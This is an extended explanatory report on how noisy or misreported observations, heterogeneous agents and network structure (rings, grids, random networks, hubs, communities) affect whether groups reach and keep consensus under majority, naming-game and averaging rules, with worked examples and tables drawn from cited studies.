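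### When some agents see less clearly than others

In the cases above, everyone faces the same noise. When noise is unequal, a group can stay permanently divided even if no agent is stubborn and the network does not keep the two sides apart.

In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025) modelled a very large population in which each newcomer observes the choices of a random sample of others and picks the best response to them. The observations are accurate, but a small sample can mislead. They proved that a mixed population is never stable when everyone has the same sample size, of two or more, but is often stable when some agents have small samples and others have large ones.

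In one of their examples, matching on blue pays 1.5, matching on red pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. An agent with a sample of two chooses blue if at least one of the two is blue. An agent with a very large sample chooses blue only if more than 40% of the population is blue. Suppose 55% of agents have samples of two and the rest have very large samples. The population has a stable state with 18% blue. A third of the small-sample agents see at least one blue and choose blue, while the large-sample agents see only 18% blue and choose red. Two random agents mismatch about 30% of the time, although everyone would earn more if all chose blue.

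Arigapudi and colleagues also tried logit choice. A stable mixture required implausibly high noise when all agents were equally noisy, but only moderate noise when some were noisier than others.

Differences in attitudes to risk can also keep a group from reaching consensus. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two players earn 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the A player gets nothing and the B player gets 3. Risk-seekers make up 30% of the group and choose A once 2% of the group has. The rest are risk-averse and wait for 88%. If the risk-seekers choose A and the others choose B, nobody wants to change. The average payoff is then 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone chose B and 4 if everyone chose A.

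Random mistakes do not end the split in this group. Leaving the split takes simultaneous mistakes by at least 28% of members, while entering it takes 12% from the all-A state and only 2% from the all-B state. Mohammadi and colleagues also considered a planner who makes some members more willing to take risks. A large enough change in enough members brings the whole group to A, but if the planner reaches too few members, making the change larger does not bring the whole group to A.

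The tipping-point formula implies that unequal misreport rates could have the same effect. Suppose blue pays 2 and red pays 1 in a large, fully mixed group that starts all red. A quarter of the members get averaged reports with f = 0.4, take them at face value and choose blue whatever the others do. The other members get perfect reports, see that 25% are blue, and stay red because they would switch only if they saw at least a third on blue. The group settles into a split that pays an average of 0.69 points per encounter, compared with 1 if everyone were red and 2 if everyone were blue. Making the bad reports less accurate would not change this result. If more than a third of the members had bad reports, though, the others would see enough blue to switch, and the whole group would end up on blue.

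## How does the shape of the network change the outcome?

Akyol and Vasconcelos's long-run formula for agents who use logit choice and averaged reports holds on every network. One can therefore keep the agents and the noise the same and change only the links between them.

### Rings, stars and grids

On a long ring, each link joins agents of different colours with probability 1/(1 + e^(βκ)), almost independently of the other links. At β = 2, the colour therefore changes about every eight agents when all reports are true and every six at f = 0.1. Even when all reports are true, two agents ten links apart match 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A large ring does not hold consensus, or even near-consensus, at any β.

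In a star, one agent, the centre, is linked to all the others, who have no other links. Each link has the same chance of a mismatch as on the ring, so a ring and a star with the same number of links have about the same number of matches. But in the star every match is with the centre. At β = 2, about 88% of the group shares the centre's colour without noise, and 83% at f = 0.1. In a star of 100 agents, the centre would typically lose about 75 points by switching, so it practically never does.

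A large square grid has a sharp threshold. A lasting majority exists only if βκ, or β(1 − 2f), exceeds ln(1 + √2), which is about 0.881. The threshold comes from Lars Onsager's 1944 solution of the Ising model of a magnet, which has the same long-run formula as this game. At β = 2 the misreport rate f must stay below 0.28, and at β = 1 it must stay below 0.06. Chen Ning Yang's 1952 formula gives the size of the majority. The table uses β = 2.

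| f | βκ | Large ring: mismatched links | Large ring: majority | Large grid: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 12% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.60 | 17% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 23% | 50% | 98.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 27% | 50% | 96% |
| 0.27 | 0.92 | 28% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.28 | 0.88 | 29% | 50% | 50% |

The difference comes from the boundaries between blue and red camps. On a ring, an agent at a boundary has one blue neighbour and one red one, so it is equally likely to choose either colour. The boundary can therefore drift back and forth without adding mismatched links. A red camp in a blue ring has two mismatched links whatever its size, so nothing stops it from growing once it exists.

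On a grid, a lone red agent among blue ones has four mismatched links, and a square camp of 100 red agents has 40. Each mismatched link divides the odds of a state by e^(βκ), which makes big camps rare. But a longer boundary can take many more shapes. It can go straight, left or right at each step, so an extra link multiplies the number of shapes by at most three. If e^(βκ) is above 3, meaning βκ is above 1.10, the odds fall faster than the number of shapes grows, and big camps stay rare. The true threshold is lower because a boundary has to close up and cannot cross the same link twice, which rules out many of those shapes.

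### Noise in the choice instead of the report

Physicists studying noise on networks have mostly looked at the randomly flipped choices described earlier, rather than misreported ones. In the majority-vote model, which M. J. de Oliveira studied on a square grid in 1992, an agent adopts its neighbours' majority colour with probability 1 − q and the other colour with probability q. If the neighbours tie, it picks either colour with equal probability. The flip rate q is distinct from the misreport rate f. Above a critical flip rate, no majority lasts in a large group.

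On the square grid this critical rate is about 0.075. *The phase diagram and critical behavior of the three-state majority-vote model* (2013) gives that figure from earlier work, and the simulations in *Phase transitions in the majority-vote model with two types of noises* (2015) reproduced it. In *Majority-vote model on random graphs*, Pereira and Moreira simulated networks of up to 10,000 agents in which every pair was equally likely to be linked. In *Quenched mean-field theory for the majority-vote model on complex networks* (2017), Huang, Chen and Shen simulated random networks in which every agent had the same number of neighbours.

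| Network | Neighbours per agent | Critical flip rate q |
|---|---|---|
| Line or ring | 2 | 0 |
| Square grid | 4 | 0.075 |
| Random links | 4 on average | 0.181 |
| Random links, equal numbers | 6 | 0.212 |
| Random links | 6 on average | 0.240 |
| Random links | 10 on average | 0.300 |
| Random links | 100 on average | 0.437 |

When agents have about four neighbours each, a majority can survive on a random network at more than twice the flip rate that destroys one on a grid. When they have a hundred neighbours each, the network's shape hardly matters, and the critical flip rate of 0.437 is almost the same as that of a fully mixed group whose members look at 101 reports.

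Huang and colleagues derived a formula for the critical rate on any network. If a small lead grows by a factor Λ each round without noise, random flips cut that factor to (1 − 2q)Λ, so the lead stops growing when q reaches ½(1 − 1/Λ). To find Λ, they weight each link by the chance that the neighbour at its other end is decisive, and take the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. If everyone has four neighbours, Λ is 1.5 and the critical rate is 1/6, as in a fully mixed group. The formula treats neighbours' colours as independent, so it also gives 1/6 for the square grid, more than double the simulated value. It is much more accurate on random networks, where neighbours rarely share other neighbours. With six neighbours each, it gives 0.233, against 0.212 in simulations.

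Real networks can be fragile. Huang and colleagues also ran the model on an email network of 1,133 university members. Members had about five outgoing links on average, yet the majority disappeared at a flip rate of 0.073, about the same as on a grid.

Mathematicians have proved only part of this. On a line, any amount of noise eventually erases the majority, according to the review of known results in De Gaspari (2025), *Fredrickson-Andersen Model and Noisy Majority Vote Process on Nonamenable Graphs*. For grids of two or more dimensions, De Gaspari calls the question a long-standing open problem, although simulations give a clear picture. Ding and Huang (2025), in *Non-ergodicity for the noisy majority vote process on trees*, proved that a majority can last at low noise on an infinite tree, a network without loops, if everyone has at least three neighbours. The length of the boundary may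 again be the reason. On a tree where everyone has three neighbours, a connected camp of 100 agents has 102 links to the outside, compared with 40 for a square camp on a grid and two on a line. De Gaspari extended the result to other networks in which every finite camp has enough links to the outside.

### Where misreports do their damage

Every report is equally likely to be wrong, but misreports do the most harm where neighbours already disagree. For example, suppose an agent on a grid follows the majority of four reports, one from each neighbour, and each report has a 10% chance of being wrong (f = 0.1). If all four neighbours are blue, the agent picks red 2.8% of the time. If three are blue and one is red, it picks red 13.6% of the time. Neighbours disagree at the boundaries between camps, so misreports are more likely to change an agent's choice there than inside a camp.

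These rates are close to those of a logit agent exactly at the grid's threshold, which goes against four agreeing neighbours 2.9% of the time and against a three-to-one majority 14.6% of the time. The misreport threshold on a grid for majority-following agents with single reports is therefore probably a little above f = 0.1. In a fully mixed group whose members draw four reports, the threshold is 0.167. This comparison of rates is not a proof, but it suggests that the same agents can withstand over a third less misreporting on a grid than in a fully mixed group.

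### Hubs

In the majority-vote model, unequal numbers of neighbours help. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Critical noise of majority-vote model on complex networks*, derived an approximate critical flip rate of

q = ½ − 0.627 × (average of k) / (average of k^1.5)

where k is an agent's number of neighbours. If everyone has 10, this gives 0.30. If 90% of agents have 5 and the other 10% have 55, the average is still 10 but the critical rate rises to 0.38. A hub bases its choice on many neighbours, so it is seldom wrong about which colour leads, and many agents then see that choice. In infinite networks with enough very large hubs, the critical rate reaches 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that the formula matches simulations well when agents have many neighbours and poorly when they have few.

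For networks with an average of six neighbours, Huang and colleagues' table lists critical rates of 0.272 for random links and 0.236 for a network with hubs, which would mean that hubs hurt consensus. The labels are probably swapped, since Pereira and Moreira found 0.240 for random links with the same average.

A single dominant hub is riskier. In a large star of majority-vote agents with q = 0.075, the others start to follow the centre whenever it flips. About half the time, most of them have changed colour before the centre chooses again, so it sees a majority for its mistaken colour. The whole group changes colour every few dozen rounds, regardless of its size. Under logit choice, the same star network kept its colour because the centre's mistakes become rarer as more points depend on its choice. So whether a hub steadies a group depends on whether it is more careful than everyone else.

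Hubs also lose their advantage if they don't use their extra neighbours. Muslim (2026), in *Topology-dependent criticality in triplet majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal on quenched networks*, studied groups of three, made up of an agent and two of its neighbours, so even a hub consults only two neighbours at a time. If the three disagree, all adopt the majority colour. If they already agree, all three switch to the other colour with probability ε. Because this noise flips a whole group rather than one agent's choice or report, its critical values can be compared with one another but not with the earlier ones. In a fully mixed population, the majority survives up to ε = 0.333. On networks with an average of eight neighbours, the critical value was 0.220 when every agent had exactly eight, 0.212 with random links and 0.203 with hubs.

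### Errors in a naming game

In the naming game, agents try to agree on one of thousands of possible words for an object. A randomly chosen speaker says one of the words on its list to a neighbour, or picks a new one if its list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Lou and Chen (2014), in *Naming game with learning errors in communications*, added a chance ρ that the hearer receives a different word, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000. As a remedy, they had each agent stop mishearing once it had been a speaker, on the idea that teaching improves learning.

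The simulations used 2,000 agents on random networks, small-world networks (mostly local links, with some rewired to random agents) and networks with hubs, all with an average of at least 40 neighbours. With the remedy, every group agreed, even at ρ = 0.5. In the nine networks of the main comparison, 185 of the 207 average times to agreement were within 10% of the time without errors, and the longest delay was 21%. The small effect is not very surprising, because the errors ended long before the groups agreed. After five rounds, fewer than 1% of agents had never spoken, while some of the networks took over 500 rounds to agree.

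The errors made agents store more words. At ρ = 0.1, roughly twice as many different words were in circulation for much of the game, and the peak number rose linearly with ρ.

Without the remedy, agents kept mishearing, and even a very low error rate stopped the groups from reaching consensus within ten million conversations. The limit was between 0.0061 and 0.0067 on random and small-world networks and between 0.0068 and 0.0073 on networks with hubs. It seems to depend on the size of the group and the time allowed, although Lou and Chen call it a threshold. Near agreement, an agent with a stray second word is three times as likely to lose it as to pass it on. In a group of n agents with error rate ρ, about ρn of them therefore hold a stray word at any moment, and the fraction of time when nobody does is roughly (2/3)^(2ρn). With 2,000 agents and ρ = 0.0065, that fraction is one in 38,000,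 and the average wait for a unanimous moment is about six million conversations. A group of 200 would be unanimous a third of the time at the same error rate.

Even beyond the limit, these groups should therefore be in near-consensus, with almost everyone using the same word. A large vocabulary helps because two errors almost never produce the same wrong word, whereas with only two options every error adds support to the same rival.

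### Tightly knit communities

The error-free naming game ends in consensus in the versions studied on networks without communities. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2009), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, ran it on a friendship network of 1,127 American school students with about nine friends each. After 10,000 rounds, one word remained in 10% of runs, two in 35% and three in 55%. Runs on an artificial network with the same size, average number of friends and clustering, but no communities, always reached consensus. In a typical run on the school network, the surviving words followed the divide between middle school and high school and, within the high school, the divide between Black and white students.

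Noise can break down such divisions, and a short calculation shows how much noise is needed. Suppose a very large group consists of two equal-sized communities, one starting all blue and the other all red. Agents follow the three-sample majority rule, and each report comes from the agent's own community with probability 90% and from the other with probability 10%.

| f | Where the two communities settle |
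|---|---|
| 0 | One 94% blue, the other 94% red |
| 0.03 | One 89% blue, the other 89% red |
| 0.05 | Both 99% on the same colour |
| 0.10 | Both 94% on the same colour |
| above 0.167 | No lasting majority in either |

The two communities can stay split while the misreporting rate f is below 0.042, because each one's majority is strong enough to withstand reports from the other. Above that rate, even the smallest imbalance between them grows until one adopts the other's choice. More misreporting therefore produces more agreement in this network, up to a point. If more than one report in eight came from the other community, the split could not last even without misreporting.

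Peng and Porter (2022), in *A Majority-Vote Model On Multiplex Networks with Community Structure*, describe an earlier study of the majority-vote model. Just below the critical flip rate, all communities favoured the same opinion. The outcome changed abruptly at a second, lower rate, below which different communities could favour different opinions. Peng and Porter's own model gives each person two sets of links, such as online and offline ties. Opposed camps were stable over a wider range of conditions when people belonged to the same community in both sets. Someone whose colleagues and friends are different people brings outside views into each group.

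The merging takes far longer in small groups that are almost separate, like the two groups of five described earlier.

Clustering, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, makes a majority easier to lose even without separate communities. In Muslim's simulations, a small-world network with 10% of its links rewired lost its majority at ε = 0.091, less than half the value for any other network with eight neighbours per agent. Rewiring more links reduced the clustering and raised this limit. Neighbours who listen to one another tend to agree already, so an agent learns little more from consulting two of them than from consulting one.

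### Sixteen agents are not a large group

Thresholds describe very large groups, but the experiments with people used networks of 7 to 36. For a small group with averaged reports, one can instead add up the probabilities of every possible state directly. The table shows the long-run share of time that a group of 16 agents, which has 65,536 possible states, is unanimous. Each agent has two neighbours on the ring and four on the four-by-four grid, whose opposite edges are joined.

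| β | f | Ring of 16 | Grid of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 26% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 11% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.3% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 34% |

In the last row, βκ is 0.8, which is below the grid's threshold of 0.881, so a large grid would have no lasting majority. The small grid is still unanimous a third of the time. At this size, unanimity becomes steadily rarer as the noise f rises, with no sudden change at 0.06.

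Unanimity should be rarer among Jones and Christakis's 16 players than on this grid, because their two teams had few links between them and wanted different colours.

Most experiments on how the network affects small groups showed players their neighbours' true choices. In *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics*, Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2022) ran 342 online groups of seven, who had up to 50 rounds to agree on blue or yellow. When nobody had a favourite colour, groups with 14 randomly placed links were about three times as likely to reach consensus in any given round as groups with 8. When two players wanted opposite colours, the extra links made no detectable difference.

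The arrangement of the links mattered less than theory about large networks would suggest. Neither a clustered network nor a dumbbell, in which one player connects two subgroups, differed reliably from random networks with the same number of links. But the estimates are rough, and when nobody had a favourite colour, clustered groups could have been anywhere from four times slower to slightly faster than random ones. A player with a favourite colour usually got the group to adopt it, but having more neighbours did not speed up agreement. In a group of seven, few players are more than two or three links apart, which leaves little room for separate camps or hubs.

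Gaisbauer and colleagues also simulated the groups. The rule that best matched the players was to follow the majority of neighbours and keep one's colour in a tie, with a 10% chance of choosing at random instead. If people choose this randomly even when every report is true, misreports add to the existing randomness, and networks that are fragile under random choices can tolerate fewer misreports.

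## What happens when agents average opinions instead of picking a side?

Under most of the rules described so far, an agent ends each round with one of a few options. Many groups have to agree on a number instead, such as a budget, a delivery date or the temperature of a room. The averaging rule is the standard model of how they might do so.

### Averaging with true reports

DeGroot (1974) described how a group could pool its members' opinions about an unknown quantity. Those opinions were whole probability distributions, but the method works just as well for single numbers. If x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions in round t, then

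x(t + 1) = W x(t)

W is a table of weights with one row per agent. Each row lists the weight that agent gives each member, including itself, and adds up to 1. The weights never change.

Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, works through an example with three people. Ann gives a third of her weight to each member of the group. Bob splits his equally between Ann and himself, and Carol gives three quarters to herself and one quarter to Bob. If Ann's opinion starts at 1 and the other two start at 0, their opinions are 0.33, 0.50 and 0 after one round, and 0.28, 0.42 and 0.13 after two. All three opinions converge to 3/11, or about 0.27.

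That consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, with weights of 3/11 for Ann's and 4/11 for each of the other two. These weights, called the agents' influence, are the only ones that add up to 1 and keep the weighted total of opinions unchanged after a round of averaging.

Agents are guaranteed to reach consensus if each can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and the group does not fall into a cycle. Suppose Ann averages Bob's and Carol's opinions while both of them copy hers. If their opinions start at 1, 0 and 0, they become 0, 1 and 1, then return to 1, 0 and 0, and alternate forever. One agent who gives some weight to its own opinion is enough to prevent this. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain that opinions then converge because someone with the lowest opinion always listens to someone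 with a higher one, and someone with the highest always listens to someone with a lower one, so the range keeps narrowing.

Golub and Jackson mainly wanted to know when the consensus is accurate. They assumed that each agent starts with an independent estimate that is right on average, and proved that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. A star network doesn't meet this condition. If everyone gives half their weight to themselves and spreads the other half evenly over their neighbours, influence is proportional to the number of neighbours, so the centre has half of the total influence however large the group is.

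When W is symmetric, meaning any two agents give each other the same weight, everyone has equal influence and the group settles on the plain average of its starting opinions. People follow such averaging rules only roughly, and Dhayalkar (2026) found in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* that language models break them badly.

### Noise that never stops

Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007), in *Distributed average consensus with least-mean-square deviation*, added an independent random error to every agent's opinion in every round. The errors have mean zero and the same variance σ². The uses they had in mind included synchronizing clocks and dividing work among computers.

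The group's opinions can be split into patterns that keep their shape under averaging. Each eigenvalue λ of a symmetric weight matrix W belongs to one such pattern, which a round of averaging multiplies by λ. The pattern in which everyone agrees has λ = 1. On a ring of 16 agents who give a third of their weight to themselves and a third to each neighbour, the slowest pattern to fade has one side of the ring above average and the other side below. Its eigenvalue is 0.949, so without noise it takes about 13 rounds to halve.

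With noise, each round multiplies the variance in a pattern by λ² and adds σ². It stops changing when V = λ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − λ²). Adding up the patterns other than the one with λ = 1 gives the group's steady disagreement:

σ² × (sum of 1/(1 − λ²))

On a complete network of 16 agents with equal weights, the other 15 eigenvalues are all 0, so the sum is 15, or 0.94 per agent. On the ring, the sum is 38.6, or 2.4 per agent. The table below gives typical distances (standard deviations) when σ is 1.

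| Network | Disagreement variance per agent | Typical distance from group average | Typical gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 16 agents | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Ring, 16 agents | 2.41 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| Complete, 100 agents | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| Ring, 100 agents | 12.9 | 3.60 | 1.61 |

Disagreement on a ring grows in proportion to the size of the group, but the gap between neighbours hardly changes. An agent on a large ring would see nothing unusual among its neighbours, even though opinions on opposite sides of the ring were far apart.

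Whatever symmetric weights the agents use, the group's average drifts, as the opinion clusters did in the Hegselmann–Krause model, and nothing pulls it back. The variance of the average grows by σ²/n per round, where n is the number of agents. (Xiao and colleagues' article gives σ², omitting the division by n.) With σ = 1, a group of 16 has typically drifted 2.5 from its starting average after 100 rounds and 10 after 1,600. The agents stay about as close to one another as they were early on, so they have no sign that they have moved.

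The noise here is in the opinions themselves, so it is a form of behavioural randomness. If the noise is instead in the reports, and agents know their own opinions exactly, an agent who gives weight w to each of d reports takes in noise with variance dw²σ². This variance is 0.22σ² on the ring and 0.06σ² on the complete network, where each agent averages many more reports. The steady disagreement per agent is 0.54σ² on the ring and 0.055σ² on the complete network, a ratio of about ten to one, compared with two and a half to one when the noise is in the opinions.

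These figures assume that each viewer sees a different error. If all 15 viewers on the complete network see the same error in a member's report, the variance of the disagreement between members is 15 times smaller, but the variance of the drift in their shared opinion is 15 times larger. This fits Salahshour and colleagues' temperature experiment, in which groups clustered around wrong numbers more often when everyone saw the same errors.

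### Listening less as time goes on

Agents can reduce the effect of noisy reports by giving less weight to their neighbours. If agents on the ring of 16 give each neighbour a weight of 0.1 instead of a third, the disagreement caused by noise falls from 0.54σ² to 0.14σ², and the variance of the drift grows 11 times more slowly. But the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement then takes 45 rounds to halve instead of 13, and with any constant weight the average opinion still drifts without limit.

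The usual remedy is to shrink the weights over time. In *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks With Imperfect Communication*, Kar and Moura (2007) set two conditions on α(t), the weight an agent gives each neighbour in round t. The sum of all the α(t) must be infinite, so that agents keep listening long enough to reach agreement, and the sum of all the α(t)² must be finite, so that the total noise they let in is limited. Weights of 1/t^β satisfy both conditions if 0.5 < β ≤ 1.

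Kar and Moura proved that if the errors are independent, average zero and have bounded variance, all agents then converge on the same number with probability 1. That number is itself random. On average it equals the starting average, and its variance is

(2Mσ²(1 − p)/n²) × (sum of all α(t)²)

where M is the number of links and p is the probability that a link fails in a given round. When a link fails, neither agent hears the other, which is a missing report in both directions. Links may fail often, and the network may even be in pieces in every round, provided that it is connected on average. Failures slow the averaging down without biasing the result, and they reduce the final error because fewer noisy reports get through.

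For the ring of 16 with σ = 1 and no failures, the trade-off looks like this:

| Weight on each neighbour in round t | Rounds to halve a difference between opposite sides | Typical final error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 13 | grows without limit |
| 1/(3t^0.6) | about 100 | 0.28 |
| 1/(3t) | about 460,000 | 0.15 |

The last row satisfies the theorem, but few groups could wait that long. The second row is far more useful, although its error is nearly twice as large. In Kar and Moura's simulations, 100 sensors had 500 links that failed 40% of the time, and each report carried noise with variance 50. With weights of 0.33/t the error fell quickly and then levelled off, while with 0.1/t it fell more slowly but ended up lower. Their formula gives typical final errors of 0.73 for 0.33/t and 0.22 for 0.1/t.

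Huang and Manton (2009), in *Coordination and Consensus of Networked Agents with Noisy Measurements*, use two agents to show what happens if the weights shrink at the wrong speed. If the weights shrink too slowly, as 1/t^β with β below 0.5, the agents reach agreement but their shared opinion drifts without limit. If they shrink too fast, with β above 1, the opinions stop drifting but settle before the agents agree. For example, two agents who start 10 apart and give each other a weight of 1/(3t²) would still be about 2 apart on average, however long they talked.

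They also simulated three agents in a line who started at 4, 1 and 2 and kept their weights constant. With true reports, all three quickly reached 2.14. When report errors were typically 0.1, their opinions were still fluctuating after 1,000 rounds, by which time the typical drift would be about 0.9.

Rajagopal and Wainwright (2008), in *Network-based consensus averaging with general noisy channels*, proved that shrinking weights also give exact consensus when the errors come from rounding or from faulty parameters. The size of the final error depends on the network, particularly on the gap between the eigenvalue for full agreement and the eigenvalue for the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly.

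Kar and Moura offer an alternative for groups that need to agree quickly. Agents keep a constant weight, stop after a fixed number of rounds, and repeat the process from their starting opinions. Each agent then averages its results across the runs. On the ring of 16 with a weight of one third, a run of 50 rounds leaves 7% of the original difference between opposite sides. Averaging 20 runs (1,000 rounds) leaves each agent with a random error of about 0.25. Agents must remember their starting opinions and restart together, so the method suits sensors better than people.

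How links come and go affects the outcome. In Kar and Moura's model, links fail in both directions at once, which preserves the group's average. *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies DeGroot averaging on networks that change at random in more general ways. These changes can help sparse networks reach consensus, but in well-connected ones they can slow learning and cause lasting disagreement.

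### When the reports are only yes or no

According to *Distributed Average Consensus Over Noisy Communication Links in Directed Graphs* (2022), most methods for averaging over noisy links assume that errors average out to zero. Misreported choices don't meet this condition because a "yes" can only be misreported as "no", so errors always push a clear opinion towards the middle.

Suppose a group is discussing a plan, and each agent's opinion x is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked. In each round, agents collect answers from one another, and each agent's new opinion is the weighted average of the answers it receives, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. An answer is false with probability f. Others then hear a member with opinion x as "yes" with probability κx + f, so the expected update is

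x′ = κWx + f

Under this rule, a shared opinion stays unchanged only if it is one half, since κ/2 + f = ½ for any f. All opinions converge to one half, whatever the starting opinions or the network. At f = 0.1, a group that is unanimously at 1 moves to 0.9, then 0.82, then 0.76. Each round multiplies the group's lead by κ, as under the copying rule, so the lead halves in 34 rounds at f = 0.01, 6.6 rounds at f = 0.05 and 3.1 rounds at f = 0.1.

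The group reaches a consensus of sorts, but everyone is undecided. Random variation in the answers moves the group's average only slightly. If 16 agents each average 16 randomly drawn answers, the group's average typically stays within about 0.07 of one half at f = 0.05. Unlike the drift under ordinary noise, this movement is limited, but only because the misreports keep the average near one half regardless of where the group started.

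A rule that forces a choice gives a very different result, as the next table shows for a large, fully mixed group that starts with a 60% lean towards "yes" at f = 0.05.

| Round | Averaging: mean opinion | Three-sample majority: share choosing "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 56% | 86% |
| 10 | 53% | 99% |
| 20 | 51% | 99% |

Misreports shrink the lead that agents see whether they average opinions or follow the majority, but only following the majority amplifies the remaining lead. However, agents who must pick a side no longer show how strongly they lean, so a group that needs an accurate number would lose information.

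Shrinking the weights over time doesn't solve the problem either. If agents give a total weight of α(t) to the reports and the rest to their own opinions, which they know exactly, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2fα(t) each round. If the sum of α(t) over all rounds is infinite, the lead still falls to zero. If the sum is finite, part of the lead remains, but so does some of the disagreement.

Stopping early is a reasonable compromise because disagreement fades faster than the lead. On a complete network with small weights, when differences between members have shrunk to 1% of their original size, the group still has 63% of its lead at f = 0.05 and 40% at f = 0.1.

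Agents can also keep part of the lead by giving their starting opinions some weight in every round. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) found that this rule, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, fits groups of language-model agents well. If the weight is 10%, the group permanently keeps 53% of its lead at f = 0.05 and 36% at f = 0.1. But members who started with different opinions never fully agree.

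### Messages that change along the way

The same loss occurs when people pass a message along without averaging, as in the game of Telephone. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, study a listener who wants to know whether something is true and hears about it through chains of people. At each step, a "no" becomes a "yes" with one probability, a "yes" becomes a "no" with another, and the message is lost with probability 1 − p.

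If both kinds of change have probability f, a message that arrives after T steps is correct with probability (1 + κ^T)/2. The listener can make up for this by hearing from many independent chains. Jackson and colleagues proved that the number of chains needed grows with their length as

1/(p^T κ^(2T))

If the number of chains grows faster than this, the listener becomes almost certain of the truth, and if it grows more slowly, the listener learns nothing in the limit. The exponent is 2T because each message leans towards the truth by only κ^T, while the random error in the average of n messages shrinks as 1/√n. In the table, p = 1, so no message gets lost. The numbers of chains show only the rough scale needed.

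| Steps | Message correct, f = 0.05 | Chains needed, f = 0.05 | Message correct, f = 0.10 | Chains needed, f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 8 | 55% | 87 |
| 20 | 56% | 68 | 51% | 7,500 |
| 50 | 50.3% | 38,000 | 50.001% | 4.9 billion |

In a branching network, this means that each person must hear from more than 1/(pκ²) people on average. At f = 0.1, that threshold is 1.6 if nobody drops a message and 7.8 if people pass on only a fifth of what they hear.

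Long chains are common online. Jackson and colleagues cite one study of internet chain letters that had travelled a median of over a hundred links, and another of a meme that people reposted more than 470,000 times, changing about 11% of the copies. Many of those changes probably left the meaning intact, so 11% is not an estimate of f.

The threshold assumes that the listener knows the rates at which messages change. Jackson and colleagues proved that if there is any uncertainty about the ratio between the two rates, the listener learns nothing from very long chains, however many there are. Suppose the listener thinks both rates are 5% and the chains have 50 steps. The listener would expect 50.3% of messages to be "yes" if the truth is "yes" and 49.7% if it is "no". But if the rates were 5.1% towards "yes" and 4.9% towards "no", about 50.7% would be "yes" even when the truth was "no", so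 the listener would confidently believe the wrong answer. This problem disappears if the listener knows that the two rates are equal, even without knowing their value.

When one kind of error is more common than the other, it helps to ignore distant sources. In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples, 10% of "no" messages become "yes" at each step and 3% of "yes" messages become "no". When the truth is "no", messages from more than seven steps away are more often false than true. A platform could therefore limit how far messages travel. If it can't track that, it could limit how many people each user may forward a message to, which reduces the share of messages that come from far away. If people pass on a fifth of messages, true messages outnumber false ones on average as long as that limit is below 4.6, whether the truth is "yes" or "no". WhatsApp introduced a limit of five to slow the spread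 of false information. A platform can apply either limit without reading messages or judging which are true.

Missing reports can carry information when people drop some messages more readily than others, whereas in the coordination game they were only a loss. If people are more likely to pass on a "yes" than a "no", hearing very little suggests that the answer is "no". Jackson and colleagues proved that over long chains, a listener who uses only the number of messages or only their content, whichever is more informative, does as well as one who uses both.

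Everyone in these chains passes on whatever they hear. If each person instead waited for three independent versions and passed on the majority, the loss would not build up with distance. At f = 0.1, about 94% of people would pass on the correct answer even at the end of a very long chain, which matches the steady majority under the three-sample rule. But the number of original sources would have to triple with every step.

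## How long does agreement take, and how long does it last?

Agents who average opinions can trade speed for accuracy by changing the weights they give one another. Agents who follow a majority rule have no weights to adjust, so their speed depends on the misreport rate and the group's size and starting point. Noise slows the group in breaking a tie and reaching near-consensus, and it shortens the time until the group loses its majority. In coordination games, noise can also shorten the time a group takes to move from the worse of two options to the better one.

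### Breaking a tie

When 10,000 agents, half blue and half red, follow the three-sample majority rule, each is equally likely to choose either colour in the first round, so the round amounts to 10,000 coin flips. The number of blue agents typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, which gives one colour a lead of about 100 agents, or 0.01 of the group. With n agents, the typical lead is 1/√n of the group.

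A small lead then grows by a factor of 1.5κ each round, so it takes ln(√n)/ln(1.5κ) rounds to grow by the factor of √n needed to become large. For 10,000 agents, that factor is 100. The last column of the table uses the full formula for the lead, including its cubic term.

| f | Growth per round | Rounds to grow a hundredfold | Rounds to reach 90% of the steady lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1.50 | 11 | 13 |
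| 0.05 | × 1.35 | 15 | 17 |
| 0.10 | × 1.20 | 25 | 28 |
| 0.15 | × 1.05 | 94 | 96 |
| 0.16 | × 1.02 | 233 | 216 |

The wait rises steeply as f approaches the threshold of 1/6 because the growth per round, 1.5κ − 1, equals 3 × (1/6 − f), which shrinks to zero. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly doubles the wait. Physicists call this critical slowing down. At the threshold, even a unanimous group loses its lead, though the lead takes over 300 rounds to fall to 0.1.

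These figures count only the imbalance from the first round, but chance adds another of about 0.01 every round. Early on, that is as large as the lead, so it can cancel the lead or double it. On balance, these chance imbalances speed up agreement, because any that survive are amplified. They shorten the time to agreement by less than one round without noise, but by about 24 rounds at f = 0.15.

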